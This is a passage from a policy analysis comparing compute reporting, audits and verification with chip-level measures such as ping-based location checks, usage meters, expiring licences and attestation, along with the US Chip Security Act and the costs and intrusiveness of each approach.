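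The inspector later picks hashes at random, and the company sends the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k random checks find at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If 0.1% of the records are false, checking 3,200 of them gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there was. If only 0.01% are false, the chance falls to 27%.

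This design is meant to stop the results of undeclared training, such as a finished model, from leaving the cluster unnoticed. It wouldn't reveal the training while it was happening, and it wouldn't block every leak. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, about 40 megabits per second could still get out of a cluster of 200,000 chips, enough to move a one-terabyte model in under three days. They expect this rate to fall as developers learn to make models' outputs exactly repeatable.

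Nobody has tested the full design on hardware, though a demonstration should need little more than a few months' work by a small team of engineers. Inspectors would also have to make sure the cluster had no other outside connection. The storage is cheap compared with a data centre, but the stored data would include customers' questions and the model's answers, which some developers have promised business customers not to keep.

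Limiting the connections between chips would be simpler than recording them. Chips that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas a chatbot's answers are small. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of chips, such as 128 per group, with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to any code. The limit would suit only chips set aside for serving customers, because it would make declared training impractical too.

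### Re-running part of the declared work

To check that a declared training run happened as described, an inspector can repeat part of it. Developers regularly save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. The inspector picks one at random, trains it further with the data and code that the developer says it used, and compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint. The two only have to match approximately, because rounding differs between runs.

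A small sample may be enough. Repeating 1% of the declared run in the example would take about 10^23 FLOP, or roughly 100 chips running for a month. The inspector could also measure how quickly the work runs and tell whether the company had logged far more chip-hours than the job needed.

The tests are hard to arrange because checkpoints, data and code are a developer's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose running them on a "trusted cluster". The inspector would supply and guard the computers so that the developer couldn't rig the result, and the developer would control what information left the building, which could be as little as "pass" or "fail". Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order", at least between rival states. A developer might also be able to fabricate checkpoints that pass a simple re-run, and researchers are still working on tests that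 would expose this.

### What the company would have to provide

| Check | What the company provides | Who sees its code, data or models |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases and cloud bills | Records of the chips it owns and rents | Nobody |
| Log audit | Job logs, and explanations of unclear entries | Auditors, for the jobs they examine |
| Meter on the building's supply | Permission to install it, and a statement of what the site is used for | Nobody |
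| Sensors at the chips | Access to the racks, and supervised recordings of all declared work | Nobody, but inspectors learn what kinds of work the chips do |
| Traffic recording | Control over every outside connection, and storage of all traffic | A secure facility, for the samples |
| Re-running | Checkpoints, data and code for the samples | A trusted cluster, which releases only the result |

Checking invoices and a building's electricity meter doesn't expose a developer's secrets, but it can't confirm a figure such as 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. To confirm one, an inspector has to examine the logs and test some of the entries, which means handling code, data or checkpoints. Compute monitoring is therefore unintrusive only if the regulator accepts rough checks or can keep the sensitive material inside a facility that both sides trust.

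A regulator doesn't need to use every check on every company. When evidence is unclear, Baker and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation, then investigating the unclear point, and only then demanding more intrusive checks on a narrow part of the work. A company whose logs matched its invoices and meter readings might never have to share a checkpoint. But if the company were sure of this, it would have less reason to report its training runs accurately, so the regulator would probably still want to re-run a few, chosen at random.

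## Chip design standards and how compliance is checked

A regulator can check a compute report against invoices, job logs and power meters without any change to the chips. A chip design standard would build some of the checking into the chip and, unlike a report, could also prevent a chip from working. The proposals range from a chip that responds to a signal, so that a regulator can work out roughly where it is, to a second processor that examines all data going in and out. Some would run on chips that companies already own, after an update to the firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware). Others need new circuits, so they would work only on future chips. All of them need adherence checks to confirm that chips in use meet the standard.

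### Working out where a chip is

The least demanding standard would require a chip to help prove its location. A trusted server at a known address sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the signature. The server checks the signature and records how long the reply took, which limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × signal speed

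Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches the server 10 ms after the server sends its request, the signal took at most 5 ms each way, so the chip is within 5 × 200 = 1,000 km of the server.

The chip is usually much closer than this limit, because cables take detours, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to compute the signature. Every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the limit, but no delay can make a chip look closer than it is. The method is therefore better at ruling out locations than at pinpointing the chip. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), treats ruling out locations as a separate and easier problem, because an export regulator mainly wants to know that a chip is not in a restricted country.

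Suppose a company says its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, and the server is in Singapore, about 300 km away. The nearest large piece of Chinese territory, the island of Hainan, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take almost 20 ms, and a 10 ms reply would rule it out. A 10 ms reply to a server in Seoul would show very little, because the Chinese border is only about 350 km away and ruling out China would require a reply within 3.5 ms. Regulators would have to place servers close to the chips wherever a restricted country is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate of several dozen servers in all.

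If the chip replies to several servers, it must be where all the circles overlap. IAPS puts the precision of such methods at 10 km to 1,000 km. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts it at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell which side of most borders a chip is on, but not to distinguish between two data centres in the same city.

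The signature matters because otherwise any computer near the server could answer. A smuggler could send the chips to Shenzhen and leave a laptop in Kuala Lumpur to reply on time. If only the chip has the key, the laptop must forward the random number to Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, and wait for the signature, which adds at least 25 ms. The number must be new each time, or the laptop could replay old signatures. The method also depends on the chip protecting its key, because if someone extracts it, the laptop can sign the number itself.

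A faster connection is another way to cheat. IAPS warns about "dark fibre", private cable that avoids the congestion and detours of the ordinary internet. Using it would cause a method based on typical internet delays to underestimate distance. Signals in the cable still wouldn't exceed the limit of 200 km per millisecond, but a radio link might, because radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond. A cautious regulator could use that speed instead and accept a radius of 1,500 km for a 10 ms reply.

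IAPS thinks a software change would probably be enough, since recent AI chips can already store a cryptographic key and sign with it. An owner can always unplug a chip or keep it off the internet, in which case there is no reply to time. Investigators can use missing replies to decide which chips to ask about, though a missing reply doesn't prove anything by itself.

### Counting a chip's operations

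A usage meter would come closer to measuring training compute. The chip accepts instructions as usual while a counter adds up the operations, and at set intervals the chip signs the total and reports it. The regulator sees only the total for each chip, not the code or data. In the earlier example of a run on 16,000 chips for 45 days, each meter would show about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, for a combined total of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

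The meters' total would not always match the figure the law requires. If the developer had saved memory by repeating the whole forward pass, the meters would count the repeated work, which the EU's rules exclude, and show about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Meters also count the computation used to answer customers' questions in the same way as training. Without more information, a meter's total is an upper limit on the chip's training compute. A cloud bill also gives an upper limit, but the meter's is tighter because it measures the work the chip did rather than its capacity.

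Firmware could report readings from the counters already in Nvidia's H100, which also track memory use and traffic on the chip's connections. Ansari calls this the cheapest design and the weakest against a determined cheat, because the chip's owner can access the counters through the firmware. It might be enough for a domestic regulator working with cooperative companies, but a tamper-resistant meter needs new silicon.

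Yonadav Shavit, a researcher whose proposal appears in Ansari's survey, would connect a chip's activity to a particular model. The chip's firmware would occasionally save a copy of the model's weights during training and hash it. Inspectors would later collect hashes from a sample of chips and compare them with the developer's account of the run. Re-running part of the training would then be a more convincing check, because the developer couldn't invent checkpoints afterwards to fit its account. Nobody has yet developed a version that is both efficient and provably secure.

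### Limiting the links between chips

Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting outside connections for groups of chips, and a standard could also build this limit into each chip. Each chip would have a list of the other chips in its authorised group, or "pod". It would check where data was going and send it at full speed within the pod, but more slowly to anywhere else. Ansari describes one version with a limit of 1 gigabyte per second outside the pod, an idea from a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

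The effect depends on whether each chip gets its own gigabyte per second or the whole pod shares one. For the 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, a full set of updates at two bytes per parameter is 400 gigabytes. A pod of 128 chips could send that in about 3 seconds if each chip had its own allowance, but would take almost 7 minutes if they shared one. An ordinary large training run exchanges results about once a second.

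Even 7 minutes may not be slow enough, because a decentralised training project called INTELLECT-1 exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. Startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, though it's unclear how well such methods work for the largest models. Ansari found no quantitative analysis of a limit that would stop frontier training and still permit legitimate scientific computing.

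No one makes chips with a built-in limit of this kind, so the limit would require a new chip design. Network equipment outside the chips could impose a similar limit sooner, but inspectors would then have to monitor that equipment.

### Licences that expire

An operating licence is a signed message from an authority that allows a chip to run for a certain time or number of operations. The chip checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuits, and checks that the licence is not a copy of an old one. It then works normally until the allowance runs out, after which it needs a new licence.

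In a scheme by the research organisation RAND, the chip then falls back to 1% of its normal performance, so a 45-day training run would take more than 12 years. RAND compared the scheme to Intel On Demand, a commercial product in which customers pay to activate features already in a processor. In another design, by the researcher James Petrie, the chip stops working altogether.

Petrie's design spreads thousands of small security blocks over the chip, each controlling a piece of essential logic, so that an attacker would have to defeat many of them. According to Ansari, each block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would take 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari suspects that each block would need more than 40,000 once designers add protection against attackers who read the secret from the chip's power use or disturb the voltage to make a check fail.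 Blocks four times the size would still use only 2% of the transistors.

Unlike location verification, a licence can stop a smuggled chip that nobody has found. If the chip had a 90-day licence, it would stop working within 90 days. A licence can also stop legitimate work if the authority makes a mistake or a political dispute arises. Some proposals would therefore require several governments to approve a licence before it is valid. No prototype of such shared control exists, and it isn't clear what should happen if one of the governments doesn't respond.

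Developers could build a simple licence check on the security features in today's chips. An owner with a laboratory might bypass it, and preventing that would take further research and new hardware.

### A second processor that applies agreed rules

The most ambitious proposal, Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG), puts the AI chip and a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure. The guarantee processor receives instructions and data before they reach the chip, along with rules that the parties have agreed on. It checks the work against those rules, keeps records, and encrypts the data that passes between chips.

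The processor can block work that breaks a rule or produce signed statements about what the chip did. A statement might give the amount of compute used to train a model, with safeguards against counting the same operations twice, or confirm which data were used in training without revealing them. The processor could also support compute accounting, location checks and operating licences.

If someone opens the enclosure, sensors detect it and either erase the secret keys or blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip. A single enclosed processor is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but if it fails or has a flaw, the whole system fails. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much the chip would slow down if all its traffic passed through another processor. AI chips exchange data constantly, so the slowdown could determine whether anyone would buy the product.

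FlexHEG needs new hardware. Its designers are confident that some version would work, but say that early versions may have to compromise on security and handle only simple rules.

### Checking that chips meet the standard

Before the factory makes any chips, independent experts can first examine the design and certify that it has the required function. Ansari reports that the FlexHEG designers recommend open-source components such as OpenTitan and Caliptra for the guarantee processor, so that anyone can examine the logic. But the finished chip may differ from the certified design. A government could insert a back door at the factory into every chip of a production run. To find it, inspectors would have to take finished chips at random, cut them open and compare the circuits with the certified plans.

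A faithful copy of a certified design can still be insecure. Researchers found a long series of weaknesses in Intel's SGX, a protected area inside its processors, only after it was on sale. Manufacturers can often fix firmware with an update, but if the flaw is in the circuits, or if an encryption method built into them becomes obsolete, the owner may have to replace the chip.

Once chips are in use, a verifier can check them remotely through attestation, a signed statement from a chip about its identity or state. At the factory, the manufacturer fuses a secret key into the chip. When the chip starts, it checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware and records hashes of what it loaded. The verifier then sends a random number, and the chip returns the number and the hashes, signed with its key. The verifier compares the hashes with those of the approved firmware. If someone has installed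 a version with the location check removed, the hashes won't match.

Nvidia already offers a commercial service, Fleet Intelligence, that monitors data-centre chips through a small program on the customer's servers. According to Nvidia, it uses attestation to confirm that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. The service monitors three generations of chips but offers attestation only for the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The older H100 can also be attested, since Intel runs a separate service that attests both it and the newer B200, singly and in groups. A regulator would need to know which of these limits come from the chip and which come from the software its owner runs.

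Attestation depends on the key staying secret. Nvidia built these protections mainly to let cloud customers share machines safely, and they don't protect the chip's operation against an owner who attacks it physically. Tamper evidence is meant to address such attacks by making a chip or enclosure show visible or electronic signs that someone has opened it, even if it can't keep them out.

How strong this has to be depends on the owner. Ansari distinguishes three groups:

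| Owner | Likely methods | What would be good enough |
|---|---|---|
| A company avoiding costs or reports | Altered firmware, disguised workloads | Signed firmware and secure start-up, which exist on high-end chips |
| A well-funded group outside government | Disturbing the voltage, reading secrets from power use | Protection that makes cheating dearer than complying |
| A government | Editing circuits with a beam of ions, or a back door added in production | Evidence that inspectors can find later |

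A government laboratory could probably defeat the protections on any single chip, but doing so for thousands of chips, one at a time, would be very slow. Ansari therefore suggests the approach of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors don't need unbreakable seals as long as they can tell when someone has broken one.

Attestation and seals are of little use for a chip that nobody knows about. A chip registry would record every AI chip's serial number or public key, its buyer and its approved location, from manufacture to destruction. The IAPS report compares this to the system mobile networks already use, in which each phone has a unique number and a network can refuse to connect one reported stolen. Collecting the first entries would be fairly easy because fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips in 2023. Keeping the registry up to date would be harder, because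 a chip often passes through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the company that uses it, and every sale would need a new entry.

Physical inspections check that the chips listed in the registry are in the data centre. An inspector can read serial numbers, look for broken seals and have a chip sign a number on the spot. Inspectors can examine a random sample instead of every chip. If an operator has removed or altered 1% of the chips in a large data centre, an inspector who examines 300 chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one. At 0.1%, the chance is only 26%. An inspection also covers only one day, and the operator could move the chips the next morning. Ansari rates ordinary inspections as deployable now, but cites a 2026 study in which Brundage and colleagues judge that the strictest kind, with short notice, destructive tests and continuous monitoring,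 is not yet feasible.

### CSET's comparison of location methods

A regulator that only wants to know where chips are can choose a method that doesn't involve the chip itself. CSET's 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips* compares five kinds of method: in-person inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software, and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, estimates from the networks that a chip connects to, and the timed replies described above, which CSET calls "ping-based location verification". Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, one of the report's three authors, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

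CSET required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. The other methods all failed the security criterion, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability.

Ping-based verification clearly wasn't chosen for its precision. It may be off by hundreds of kilometres, whereas IAPS reports that satellite positioning is accurate to between 3 and 100 metres, and network-based methods to between 50 and 500 metres in most cities. But the owner of a chip can't make a ping travel faster than physics allows, and the other methods are easier to defeat. Someone can fake a satellite signal with about $200 of equipment, and the real signal may not reach a chip indoors. Network-based methods rely on public infrastructure that an owner can manipulate, and they typically also need an antenna on the chip. Video is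 presumably weak because a recording can show the right serial numbers on the wrong chips.

CSET recommends that BIS, which enforces the export rules, at first accept any method that meets the criteria. It prefers ping-based verification, partly because of a cost simulation, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It expects location checks to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but says nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter. Ping-based verification also doesn't show who is using a chip, and well-resourced smugglers might make a chip appear to be somewhere it isn't, according to Voltgrid News.

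### What exists and what is still a proposal

Ansari rated all twenty mechanisms in an April 2026 taxonomy on a four-level scale. "Currently deployable" means a production system or working prototype exists. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. Where sources disagreed, Ansari used the lower rating.

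| Mechanism | Ready or nearly ready | Still needs research |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | In software: near-term | With strong tamper resistance in hardware: requires R&D |
| Usage metering | None | Tamper-resistant meter: requires R&D |
| Limits on links | Equipment outside the chips: near-term | Limits in the chips: speculative |
| Expiring licences | Simple checks built on existing security features: near-term | Licences that hold up against a determined owner: require R&D |
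| FlexHEG | None | Requires R&D |
| Attestation | Commercial versions: near-term | Versions that resist governments: require R&D |
| Chip registry | Near-term | None |
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable | None for ordinary inspections |

Hardware is unlikely to replace compute reports soon. The functions that show where a chip is and whether it is genuine are nearly ready, but those that would measure how much training it has done, or stop the training, are the furthest away. Ansari finds the same mismatch between need and readiness for international treaties, which would need metering and proof of training most because the parties wouldn't trust each other's reports.

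Some of these ratings may already be a little pessimistic. According to the taxonomy, security features on Nvidia's chips didn't yet work across several chips at once, which would rule them out for any large training run. Intel's service now attests groups of H100s and B200s. This still falls far short of a signed account of a run on 16,000 chips, because confirming that each chip is genuine doesn't show what the chips computed together.

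### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to passing a location-verification requirement for advanced chips. The May 2025 House version of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require that these chips have security mechanisms before companies can export them, starting with location verification, according to Legis1, a website about legislation. Chip makers would also have to tell the department if chips might have gone to a restricted buyer, and the department would study further protections, according to *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece.

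A separate Senate version by Tom Cotton is somewhat broader. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, it also covers re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. Companies would have to report tampering, and the government would phase in stronger "secondary" protections later.

The Chip Security Act might not require any change to the chips. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a replacement text proposed in July of that year, listed three acceptable mechanisms: ping-based verification through a trusted server, regular audits at the customer's site, and certifications from a US company that it still controlled and could account for all its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) described much the same choice in November 2026. Only ping-based verification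 is a chip design standard, so a company that chose audits could export the same chips as before.

If the Act became law in December 2026 with the 180-day deadline, companies would have to meet the requirement by June 2027. Designing and manufacturing a new chip takes far longer than 180 days, so in practice companies could comply only through software, audits or certifications.

None of the three mechanisms in the draft can disable a chip, either remotely (a kill switch) or whenever it is outside a permitted area (geofencing). IAPS describes geofencing as "region locking", as with printers that reject cartridges from another part of the world. It would be a fairly small technical addition to a chip that already had both location verification and an expiring licence, because the authority could refuse to renew the licence of any chip in the wrong place. However, the draft also let the Commerce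 Department accept other mechanisms, and the Senate version's later protections could go beyond location. A buyer worried about kill switches would therefore want the final law to exclude them explicitly.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. In early December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to let it be added to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that by 9 December the Act was not yet law, but the House's final version of the defence bill included it and two other bills on chip exports, and Congress was on track to pass the package within days.

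Some buyers will face a similar requirement whatever Congress does. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence, a service that lets them prove the identity and location of their chips to BIS auditors. The service already covers more than 100,000 chips. It judges location partly from signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts or what happens to a company that refuses.

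### Chips already in use

A new standard applies to new sales, and chips already sold keep working. If a firmware update is enough to meet the standard, owners can update older chips, but a smuggler has no reason to install an update that reports the chip's location. Older chips may also have weaker security for such an update to rely on. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported that Nvidia's Blackwell chips have more advanced attestation than the previous two generations.

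Tavenner cites one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If all of these chips were as fast as an H100 and ran in one cluster at 40% utilisation, they would perform 10^26 FLOP in about a week. They are presumably scattered among many owners, but a rule that starts in 2027 will not affect them unless they break or someone resells them.

Functions that need new silicon would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and 4 years to develop them, and that it would take another 4 years before enough of the world's chips had them. If the work began now, chips with these functions would be widespread enough between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034.

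The second stage might go faster because the world's stock of AI chips is growing quickly. If total AI compute kept growing 4.1-fold a year, as Kumar and Manning assumed for the years to 2028, the chips made before a new feature arrived would supply only about 6% of the total two years later. But those chips would still be just as useful to their owners, who could use better training methods to train more capable models on them than before.

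## Cost and intrusiveness compared

A fair comparison of compute monitoring and chip measures holds the level of trust constant. A compute report that nobody checks will always look cheaper than a chip function built to withstand attack by a government laboratory, because the report provides much weaker evidence. A regulator may be willing to take a developer's word, may want an auditor to go through the records, or may need evidence that holds up even if the company is lying. Chip measures also vary in the strength of the evidence they provide. The July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act would have let a company certify that it could account for its chips. A signed reply from the chip is better evidence than a certificate, and a sealed enclosure that erases its keys when someone opens it is better still.

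The published cost estimates are hard to add up because they are in different units (hours, dollars and years) and most cover what a government would spend, not what companies would.

### Reports, audits and re-runs

The best figure for plain reporting comes from the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, which estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all companies together (Federal Register, 2024). The department thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. If 15 did, each would spend about 333 hours a year on its reports, or roughly eight weeks of one person's time. At $240,000 a year per full-time employee, the Congressional Budget Office's assumption for the department's own staff, 5,000 hours would cost about $600,000, or $40,000 per company. Lawyers and engineers at an AI company probably cost two or three times as much. Even so, the expense would hardly matter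 to a company like Anthropic, which spends $40,000 on compute and infrastructure about every half-minute.

Reporting the training total would probably have taken very little of that time. The first notification was only an email. Most of the work came afterwards, when officials sent questions about security, red-teaming and who held the model's weights. A company also had to keep writing to the department for seven quarters after its last reportable activity, even if it had nothing new to report.

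Reporting is also quick to set up. President Biden signed the executive order on 30 October 2023, and the department sent out its mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, less than three months later.

Official estimates for state laws cover only the government's costs. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the September 2025 text, estimated that the Office of Emergency Services might spend "in the low millions of dollars annually" on reviewing incident reports and risk summaries. The Department of Technology might need hundreds of thousands a year to advise on the law's definitions, and the state's Justice Department at least the low hundreds of thousands if it hired enforcement staff. None of this would pay for checking training compute, because the state doesn't collect compute figures under SB 53. The compute threshold itself costs the state almost nothing, and the expense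 comes from overseeing the companies above it.

California also came close to requiring audits. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement in September 2025. According to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), the state's Justice Department expected the bill to cost it $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. The estimate excludes the auditors' fees, which developers would have paid. The auditors would have checked whether a developer followed its safety protocol, which is a different job from checking how much compute it used.

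Compute audits might cost roughly $12 million a year in total, or $2.4 million per company, assuming ten full-time auditors at each of the five companies that SB 27 targets and $240,000 per auditor. Ten is a guess, but even fifty per company would be a tiny expense for a business whose compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion in three months.

The cost of an audit would matter much more to a small developer. At the rental price Heim and Koessler used in 2024, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, so a $2.4 million audit would add a third. Auditors have to learn even a small company's systems. Lowering a compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP therefore makes audits more expensive relative to training, unless the law also has a spending test.

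Verifying the claims of a company that may lie takes more equipment, though the computing is affordable. Re-running 1% of a 10^25 FLOP training run takes about 100 H100s for a month, which costs about $130,000 at $1.80 per chip-hour. The larger costs are probably the secure facility for the re-run, its guards, and the remaining development work. Compute monitoring at this level also involves hardware, such as sensors on power cables and recorders on network links, but it doesn't involve changing the chip.

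### Firmware, new silicon and inspections

At the low end, IAPS estimates that a software-only location check would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that the cost could be this low because the chips already have the communication hardware they need, so Nvidia would only have to issue a firmware update. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* also gives a figure of under $1 million, but the figure appears to come from the same research rather than a separate estimate.

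Spread over 100,000 chips, $1 million is $10 per chip, or less than six hours' rent for an H100. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia's existing service covers more than 100,000 chips and is free to customers. Nvidia still has to run the service, and customers' staff still have to install it and deal with auditors. In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published in May 2025, Hoefer (2025) called tracking every advanced chip "not currently a viable solution". The scale of Nvidia's service weakens that objection, but it doesn't show that the checks would work against an owner determined to defeat them.

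The IAPS figure covers the technology but not the work of officials who have to act on the results. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the act would cost the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) $12 million from 2026 to 2031. That would pay for the equivalent of ten full-time employees to write rules, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and report to Congress. At about $2 million a year, the cost to the government is similar to what California expected to spend on SB 53. A government looking only at its own budget would therefore have little reason to prefer a reporting law to a location requirement.

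This estimate doesn't show that the Act would also be cheap for chip makers. The Congressional Budget Office found that the Act's mandates would cost private companies less than $214 million a year, the level at which federal law treats such costs as large. But it counted only the duty of companies without export licences to answer the department's requests for information. It left out the cost of adding location checks because advanced chips already need a licence, and the office doesn't treat new licence conditions as mandates. It also expected the department to refuse more licences, but didn't estimate the cost of the lost sales.

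In June 2026, the House Rules Committee (2026) posted a proposed amendment that would require an analysis of the potential costs of chip security mechanisms and a recommendation of a set that is both effective and cost-effective.

Ansari collects estimates of the time and chip area needed for functions that require new silicon. A usage meter would take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread. Firmware is much faster. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes export checks that could be in place in about a year.

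A meter's security blocks take up little chip area and would probably add little cost, but any loss of speed would be expensive. If a new function slowed every chip by 1%, a company with Anthropic's compute bill would lose about $100 million worth of computing a quarter. The slowdown from the FlexHEG guarantee processor is unknown, but it could therefore cost more than developing the processor.

Physical inspection costs more as the number of sites and visits grows, whereas a server can ping every chip daily for almost no extra money. If one official on $240,000 a year could inspect 40 sites a year, each visit would cost $6,000 in salary alone. At that rate, the $1 million that IAPS allows for several years of software checks would pay for fewer than 170 visits.

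Georgetown's CSET, whose researchers recommend ping-based checks, compared them with physical inspections in more detail. It simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling the cost of each method and the number of diverted chips it would find. Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any scenario. CSET still concluded that the best system would probably combine ping-based checks with a small number of inspections.

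The simulation is good evidence about which method to buy first. But its ten million scenarios all depend on the same model of how smuggling and detection work, so they are not independent tests. The number of chips found per dollar also doesn't show whether either method is worth its cost. The simulation was about finding smuggled chips, so it isn't evidence about whether a location check or a compute report is the cheaper way to learn about training.

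### What leaves the company and who receives it

In the simplest form of compute monitoring, a developer reports one number, the compute used to train a model, to one regulator. But a rival that learned this number could combine it with tests of the released model to estimate how efficient the developer's training methods are. The developer would probably guard that information more closely than the compute figure itself.

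The 2024 proposal would have collected plans for the next six months as well as compute totals, and those plans would show when a large new model was likely to appear. In the Federal Register, the Commerce Department called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public for advice on how to collect and store it. The Defense Production Act's confidentiality protection would have ended if the President decided that withholding the information was contrary to national defence.

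California has rules that could protect a compute total if the state collected one. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains that the Office of Emergency Services must restrict reports on internal use of models to staff who need to know, and that the public can't obtain them through records requests. Developers can also remove trade secrets from the documents they publish if they describe and justify the removal and keep the full version for five years.

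An auditor sees far more than the total compute used, including the code or data behind some jobs. Full verification is more intrusive because it also involves the developer's checkpoints and, with traffic recording, questions from customers who don't know about the training runs.

Cloud providers can do some of this checking while exposing less confidential information. Ansari describes a proposal in which a provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and issues a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Providers could also use software that recognises training from power use, network traffic and chip activity. Such software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but no one has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work.

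Even software that identifies AI training with 95% accuracy would leave many honest customers answering questions. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are AI training, and the software is right 95% of the time for both kinds. It would flag 95 of the training jobs and 495 of the others, so about five in six flags would be false. Counting chip-hours first would avoid most of these false flags, because few customers use enough chips to need checking.

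A location check reveals less about the company's work than any of these. Transformer points out that the check doesn't give the chip's exact location or expose the data the chip is processing. But replies from all of a company's chips would show roughly how many it has and in which countries, which competitors would like to know. With Nvidia's service, the operators hold the location data and BIS can obtain it through audits. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia didn't say in its announcement whether it will share the data with BIS at other times.

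A usage meter would report each chip's total use to the regulator, revealing about as much as a company-wide compute account that isn't broken down by purpose. Physical inspection is harder to limit, because inspectors who come to read serial numbers also see the building, cooling and network equipment.

### Who could stop the chip

A compute report doesn't give anyone a technical means of stopping a chip. A regulator can fine a developer or ask a court for an order, and SB 27 would let California cap the compute used for research, but the company's own staff would have to make the change. The company could contest the order first. With an expiring licence, by contrast, the chip slows down or stops unless the authority renews it, and the owner has to object afterwards.

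According to the CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, the bill's text rules out reading it as requiring features that could limit what a chip does, such as a kill switch or geofencing. The fund, which supports the bill, says that this forbids such features, but the bill's wording seems weaker than that. It wouldn't stop a chip maker from adding a kill switch or a later Congress from demanding one.

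A chip function built for one purpose can later serve another. Martin reports that in May, Nvidia was promoting Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to see their chips around the world on one screen, monitor their health and confirm their integrity. By the end of November, Nvidia planned to make it compulsory for foreign neoclouds, to help enforce American export rules. This did not require changing the chips. The counters on an H100 exist for debugging, but Ansari describes a proposal to add logic that would stop them exceeding a maximum set by a licence, and another for chips that halt after a fixed number of operations. A regulator with a tamper-resistant meter already has most of what it needs to impose a cap.

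Governments can also put compute reports to new uses. The 2024 proposal came out of an order on safe AI, but one of its stated purposes was to help officials decide whether to stimulate the development of models for the defence industry. SB 27 would use monthly reports to enforce a limit. However, a government usually needs a new rule to change how it uses the reports, and companies can read and challenge that rule. Changing what a chip does may take only a firmware update or a new setting on a remote server.

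Buyers can suspect a chip of having tracking or shutdown functions even when no law requires them. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) recounts that China's cyber regulator met Nvidia in the summer of 2025 over "serious security issues" with the H20 chip. According to the regulator, unnamed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. A location requirement would make the tracking claim true of many exported chips and could make the shutdown claim more believable.

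### New security weaknesses

The main new weakness of compute reports is that they give spies a target, as Sastry and colleagues warned. The 2024 proposal would have made the reports more tempting by adding training plans and descriptions of each company's cybersecurity. Audits add detailed logs that link jobs to code and data. Re-running training requires moving checkpoints, which contain the model's weights, into another building that someone could break into. Stealing a checkpoint would do far more damage than learning that a model took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

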